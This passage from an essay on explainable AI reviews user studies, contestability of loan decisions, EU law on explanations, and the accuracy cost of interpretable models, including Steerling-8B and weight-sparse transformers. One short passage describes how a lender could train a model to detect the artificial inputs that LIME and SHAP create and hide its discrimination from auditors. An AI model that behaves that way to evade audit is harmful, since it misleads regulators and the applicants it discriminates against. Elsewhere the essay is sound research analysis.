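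These numbers don't show that explanations without feedback are harmful, because they don't come from a comparison with the same predictions shown without explanations. And, as Berger and colleagues point out, none of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback. The idea is promising, but feedback isn't always available outside the laboratory. A bank, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

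In two experiments described in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. A global explanation like this may therefore help people decide when to use a model, even if explanations of single predictions don't help them judge its answers. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) also reports a benefit from explanations.

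### Contesting a decision

In most of these experiments, whoever provides the explanation has no reason to mislead the reader. But a lender explaining a loan rejection may want to avoid an appeal, while the applicant wants grounds for one.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post hoc methods are unsuitable when interests conflict, as they do between a lender and a loan applicant. The lender chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings, and different choices give different explanations. There is usually no single correct explanation to compare them with, so the applicant can't show that the lender made the wrong choice.

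The lender could hide the effect of a missed payment without lying by choosing a baseline applicant who had also missed one. The missed payment would then correctly get a score of 0.

A lender could also build the model so that the method gives a misleading explanation. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to do this with LIME and SHAP. A model can be trained to detect the artificial inputs that these methods create, return harmless outputs for them, and discriminate only against real people.

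Even a faithful explanation may not give people enough to contest a decision. Günther and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Freiesleben and colleagues which shows that post hoc explanations are insufficient for contesting algorithmic decisions. This may be because an applicant who wants to overturn a rejection has to show that something was wrong, for instance that the lender's records were false, that its rule was illegal, or that it approved similar people. The explanation "you missed a payment" helps an applicant who never missed one correct the record, but a list of the data used would have revealed the same error. If the record is correct, the applicant still doesn't know whether the lender gave the missed payment a reasonable weight.

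Regulators face a related problem. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that post hoc methods can't certify that a model reasons fairly. Their example is a model that approves two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute but judges them by different criteria, penalising one more for debt and rewarding the other more for income.

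This argument is about proving that a model is fair, which is harder than proving that it isn't. A regulator who can run the model can show that it discriminates by finding one applicant for whom changing only ethnicity changes the decision. But finding no such applicant in a few thousand tests doesn't rule out discrimination in untested cases or through related features such as postcode. The regulator also has to make sure that the lender uses the same model on real applicants.

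People making decisions may not want to look at an explanation, even when one is available. Harvard Business School reports an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers. They were happy to use AI predictions but avoided explanations when fairness conflicted with their pay.

### What EU law requires

EU law gives people some rights to an explanation, but it doesn't require a particular method. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In a February 2025 judgment about an Austrian mobile phone customer (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice interpreted this to mean that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to challenge the decision.

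A feature ranking alone probably wouldn't satisfy this. An applicant who reads "income, missed payments, postcode" learns which data mattered most, but not how the lender used them or what would have changed the result. Adding SHAP scores wouldn't solve the problem, because a score doesn't show what happens when a feature changes. A ranking is also a doubtful description of the principles the lender applied if it depends on the explanation method or reverses when the lender retrains the model.

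A counterfactual is closer to what the Court suggested, but it can be true and still hide the grounds for a challenge. "You would have got the loan with €5,000 more income" may be correct even if the lender requires €5,000 less income from applicants of another ethnic group.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that the organisation bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include systems for assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

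A faithful ranking might cover part of the "main elements", although it is unclear how much detail that phrase requires. A ranking alone would fail here too, because it can't describe the system's role. No analysis of the model could reveal whether a low score leads to automatic rejection or to a review by a loan officer, because that isn't a property of the model.

Under the Act passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for Annex III systems until as late as 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 depends on which systems count as high-risk, such a delay could leave it with little practical effect until then.

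### A trial that could settle the disagreement

Most existing trials are too small to detect the effect Haag found. A trial with two equal groups needs about 1,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. About 390 per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2, which would matter more in practice.

A convincing trial would use professionals doing their normal work, such as loan officers assessing old applications whose outcomes are known. The model would make mistakes at a realistic rate, some of them because of a hidden flaw that participants had no warning about. The researchers would randomly assign each person to see one of the following:

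- the model's prediction alone,
- the prediction with a post hoc explanation,
- the prediction with a fake explanation that looks similar but belongs to another case,
- the prediction with a tool for changing the inputs and running the model again,
- the prediction and full calculation of an interpretable model that gives the same predictions on the test cases.

Half of each group would learn the true outcome after every case. The main results would be how often people follow correct predictions and how often they overrule incorrect ones.

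If real explanations did no better than fake ones, any advantage over predictions alone would probably come from persuasion or extra attention. If real explanations helped people overrule more of the model's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct predictions, defenders of post hoc methods would have the evidence they need. But if the tool for running the model, or the interpretable model, worked better, defenders would still have to explain why anyone should prefer post hoc explanations.

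Testing whether explanations help people contest decisions requires a separate version of the trial, in which the participants are rejected applicants and some of the rejections are wrong. The people who choose the explanations should have a financial incentive to prevent appeals. The researchers could then measure whether applicants appeal wrong decisions more often than right ones, and whether an independent reviewer overturns the wrong decisions.

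## What interpretability by design costs in accuracy

Many researchers think accuracy and interpretability trade off, so that a model people can read will usually predict less accurately than one they can't. Others, including Rudin, deny that there is any general trade-off. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes this second group as believing that the trade-off is uncommon in practice.

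In one limited sense, the first camp has to be right. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models someone could use, $\mathcal{F}_I$ the interpretable ones among them, and $L$ the average error on new cases. The cost of interpretability is then

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_I} L(f) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f) \ge 0,$$

because the best model in a smaller set can't beat the best model in a larger one. But the cost is zero if one of the best models happens to be interpretable. Training also never finds the best possible model, because data are limited and a flexible model can learn noise. An interpretable model can therefore predict better in practice.

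Rudin's claim is strongest for data with meaningful features, such as age or the number of missed payments. Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data once it has been carefully prepared, and that people who can read a model can also spot and fix errors in the data. In slides for the Philadelphia Fed, Rudin makes the broader claim that interpretable models can match black boxes in computer vision too.

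### Tables where interpretable models keep up

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition for explainable models. It released about 10,000 applications for home equity loans, with 23 features each, and asked entrants to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half of them did.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe an entry from a team that included Rudin. It was an additive model with two layers, which first calculates ten partial risk scores and then combines them. They compared it with standard methods, both on the original features and on yes/no features made by splitting each original one at a few thresholds:

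| Model | Original features | Yes/no features |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% |

The differences in the last column are much smaller than the variation of about two percentage points between test sets. Preparing the features mattered more than the choice of model. However, XGBoost can choose its own thresholds, so its lower score on the original features suggests that better settings might have improved it. The team's earlier paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), gives a plausible reason for the tie: most algorithms perform almost equally well when every feature is meaningful in itself.

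The winning entry was even simpler. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), it had two rules with three conditions each and was 72% accurate, while the best models reached about 74%. FICO had data scientists predict each model's output from its explanations and scored the entries on how accurately and quickly they did so, which gave a very short model an advantage.

A model that fits in a sentence or two gives up only two percentage points of accuracy, but a lender that wants to rank applicants by risk would lose more by using it. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a random defaulter gets a higher risk score than a random non-defaulter. Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.62 for the winning algorithm and 0.81 for their own model. The 0.62 looks too low, since a yes/no rule that is right 71% of the time on balanced data should get about 0.71, but even that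 would be clearly worse than 0.81.

A much larger study, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, September 2026), compares an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with newer models. The researchers used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey to identify those who had had a heart attack. They compared ten models, including two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN v2, which learn from many other tables in advance and need no further training on a new one. Before the comparison, they set 0.005 as the largest difference in AUC they would treat as negligible.

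| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| TabICL | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 |
| EBM | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8430 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.8395 |

The EBM was statistically equivalent to eight of the nine other models. The ninth, TabPFN v2, did slightly worse than the EBM, probably because it used samples of 10,000 people instead of the full training data.

This is good evidence that the EBM lost no important accuracy on this task. But plain logistic regression was also within 0.005 of the best model, so there was almost no room for complex models to do better. A test like this can't show how much interpretability reduces accuracy when the data contain patterns that simple models miss. The choice of features again mattered far more than the choice of model. The scores in the table are for models without two features that can be consequences of heart disease: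 a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest scan. Including them raised every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models.

### Tables where simple models lose

On some other datasets, the simplest models do much worse. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, report the following results, using a score (macro F1) that gives every class equal weight and is 1 for a perfect classifier:

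| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Forest type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Gesture phases | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

For credit risk, logistic regression scores almost as well as XGBoost. For gestures, it scores about two-thirds lower than XGBoost, and a decision tree scores almost a third lower. These results refute the idea that any interpretable model is accurate enough, but they don't refute Rudin's claim, because the comparison doesn't include an explainable boosting machine or an optimised sparse tree, either of which might have closed part of the gap.

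But EBMs have limits too. Suppose three independent features are each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the outcome is their product, $x_1x_2x_3$. Knowing two of the features doesn't help to predict the outcome, because the third is equally likely to keep the sign or reverse it. An EBM limited to single features and pairs therefore does no better than chance, while a tree with eight leaves is always right. The loss of accuracy depends on whether the form of the model suits the pattern in the data, and nobody knows that pattern in advance.

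Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, show that the choice among interpretable models matters. They tested twelve methods on 216 real datasets, using four of the methods for both numerical and yes/no outcomes. For numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked first, symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came close behind, and ordinary linear models were among the worst. For yes/no outcomes, EBMs had only a slight advantage, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

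The study is large, but it has no black-box baseline, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models. It does show a trade-off among interpretable models. Polynomial regression, for example, predicted numerical outcomes better than ordinary linear regression, but its formulas had many more terms.

Elhadri and colleagues' own model is a neural network that bases its predictions on the latents of a sparse autoencoder. It scores 0.634 on gestures, almost matching XGBoost, and 0.878 on forest types. They call it fully interpretable, which seems too generous. They fit the rules that describe the latents after training, can't always find a rule, and often find one that covers only some of the cases that activate a latent. A typical forest prediction uses 115 latents. A person can therefore read much less of this model than of a short tree.

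### Images

An interpretable image model first has to turn pixels into something a person can recognise, so its results depend on how well it does that. In the 2019 paper that introduced the prototype network Rudin describes, the prototype versions were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate at identifying birds than ordinary versions of the same networks, and some were more accurate.

Concept bottleneck models lost a similar amount of accuracy at identifying birds in Koh and colleagues' 2020 experiments. An ordinary network identified about 82% of birds correctly. A concept model reached about 80% when its two parts were trained together and about 76% when they were trained independently. On knee X-rays, the concept models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network.

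The 80% accuracy figure may understate the accuracy lost when a model's concepts must mean what their labels say. Joint training allows concept leakage, which independent training largely prevents. On this reading, a loosely interpretable bird classifier lost about two percentage points and a stricter one about six. The loss can be far larger with fewer concepts, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's 22-concept example.

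These results support a weaker claim than Rudin's. Interpretable image models can come close in accuracy to ordinary networks of the same size, at least for tasks with good concepts or distinctive parts. But the networks are several years old, so the results don't show whether the gap would stay small for today's largest vision models.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' language model Steerling-8B is the most ambitious test of whether the cost grows with scale. It has 8 billion parameters, most of them in a transformer, the usual type of network for language. For each position in a text, the transformer produces a list of numbers $h$, from which an ordinary model would calculate a score for every possible token. Steerling first divides $h$ into three parts:

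$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 labelled concepts. The second, $\hat{u}$, is a similar sum for about three times as many unlabelled concepts, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The model's last step is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

This layer doesn't restrict what the model can compute, because the residual supplies whatever the concepts leave out. Training therefore has to encourage the model to use the concepts, for instance by randomly dropping parts of the residual. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual from a smaller version of the model, which forces every prediction to go through the concepts. That version lost enough capability that they kept the residual, which is direct evidence of a trade-off between interpretability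 and capability within a single design.

In the finished model, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to token scores. That figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so the share from labelled concepts is smaller.

Madsen and colleagues tested how the loss of accuracy changes with scale by training two types of language model, each with and without the concept layer, across three orders of magnitude of compute. They conclude that the layer causes a small, fixed loss. Error even fell slightly faster with compute in the models that had the layer. But the layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling-8B. They acknowledge that this puts the smallest models at a disadvantage and exaggerates the improvement. The same distortion could hide a modest loss that grows with scale, so their conclusion is plausible but not secure.

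They also report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained on roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. According to their fit for ordinary models, that much extra compute should reduce the error by about 4–15%, so the other models ought to do better even if the concept layer did not reduce accuracy at all. Interpretability therefore should not be blamed for the whole gap. The models may also differ in their data and training methods, so the concept layer's true effect on accuracy could be larger or smaller than the gap suggests.

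Steerling-8B is tiny by current standards. Its training took about $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly a quarter as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, about 130 times Steerling-8B's total, to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Today's leading models almost certainly exceed that threshold, although their developers rarely publish exact figures.

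### Weight-sparse transformers

Steerling makes only the last step of the computation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the whole computation easier to follow. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

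They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the network fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones in ordinary models with the same overall error. The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

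Another circuit helps the model close a list with the right number of brackets. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and cause mistakes. Very long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This prediction is better evidence that they understand the circuit than the circuit's small size is.

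Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. For a model with a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, thousands of times as many.

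Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists the extra compute and the difficulty of scaling as open problems. Researchers have made some progress in interpreting the models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

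### Costs other than accuracy

Concept models need labels that ordinary models don't. Guide Labs trained a separate model to label about 11 billion passages, because no group of people could have labelled that many. In a test on a small sample of concepts, people rated the automatic names at 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people at 3.50. This suggests that the names are sensible, but the labelling model could still attach them to the wrong passages.

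The concepts also needed extra training to become useful. When Madsen and colleagues artificially strengthened individual concepts in a late version of the model, roughly a third never became active at any strength they tried. They concluded that the model had never encountered such interventions in training, so they added a training phase for them.

For tabular data, the extra training time is usually manageable. Billa and colleagues found that an algorithm for optimal sparse trees took about 100 times as long as a standard one, but they capped each final training run at five minutes. Interpretable models can be much faster to use once trained. In the heart study, the EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

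Much of the computation in a model designed to be interpretable can remain unreadable. About 96% of Steerling-8B's parameters are outside the concept layer. A person can see that the concept "sports" raised the score of a word, but not how the transformer detected that the passage was about sports. In an EBM, a person can inspect every term. Comparing "interpretable" models only on accuracy leaves out how much of each model a person can read.

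### What would settle the question

For tabular data, researchers should choose datasets on which complex models clearly beat logistic regression, because a loss of accuracy from interpretability can't show up on the others. They should tune the black boxes as carefully as the interpretable models, limit the interpretable models' size in advance, such as to 20 rules or 50 terms, and report how accuracy changes as the limits tighten. If an interpretable model came within a small margin of the black boxes' accuracy on nearly all of these datasets, Rudin would be right about tabular data in general, not only about the easy datasets.

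For language, the best test would be to train matched models on the same text with the same total compute, including the compute spent on labelling:

- an ordinary model,
- a model with a concept layer and a residual,
- a model with a concept layer and no residual,
- a weight-sparse model.

Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of interpretable models up to GPT-3's ability. That would be a sensible first target, but a convincing answer for leading models would require interpretable models far more capable than GPT-3.

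The results would be easiest to compare as a compute multiplier, the number of times the ordinary model's compute that each design needs to match its error. On Guide Labs' fit for ordinary autoregressive models, reducing the error by 1% takes about 18% more compute, so even a small gap in error can take a lot of compute to close. If the multiplier for concept models stayed close to 1 as they grew, while labelled concepts accounted for a rising share of the predictions, the trade-off would be minor for that kind of interpretability. If the multiplier rose with scale, or stayed low only because the residual and the unlabelled concepts accounted for most of the predictions, those who argue that interpretability trades off against accuracy would be right about language models.
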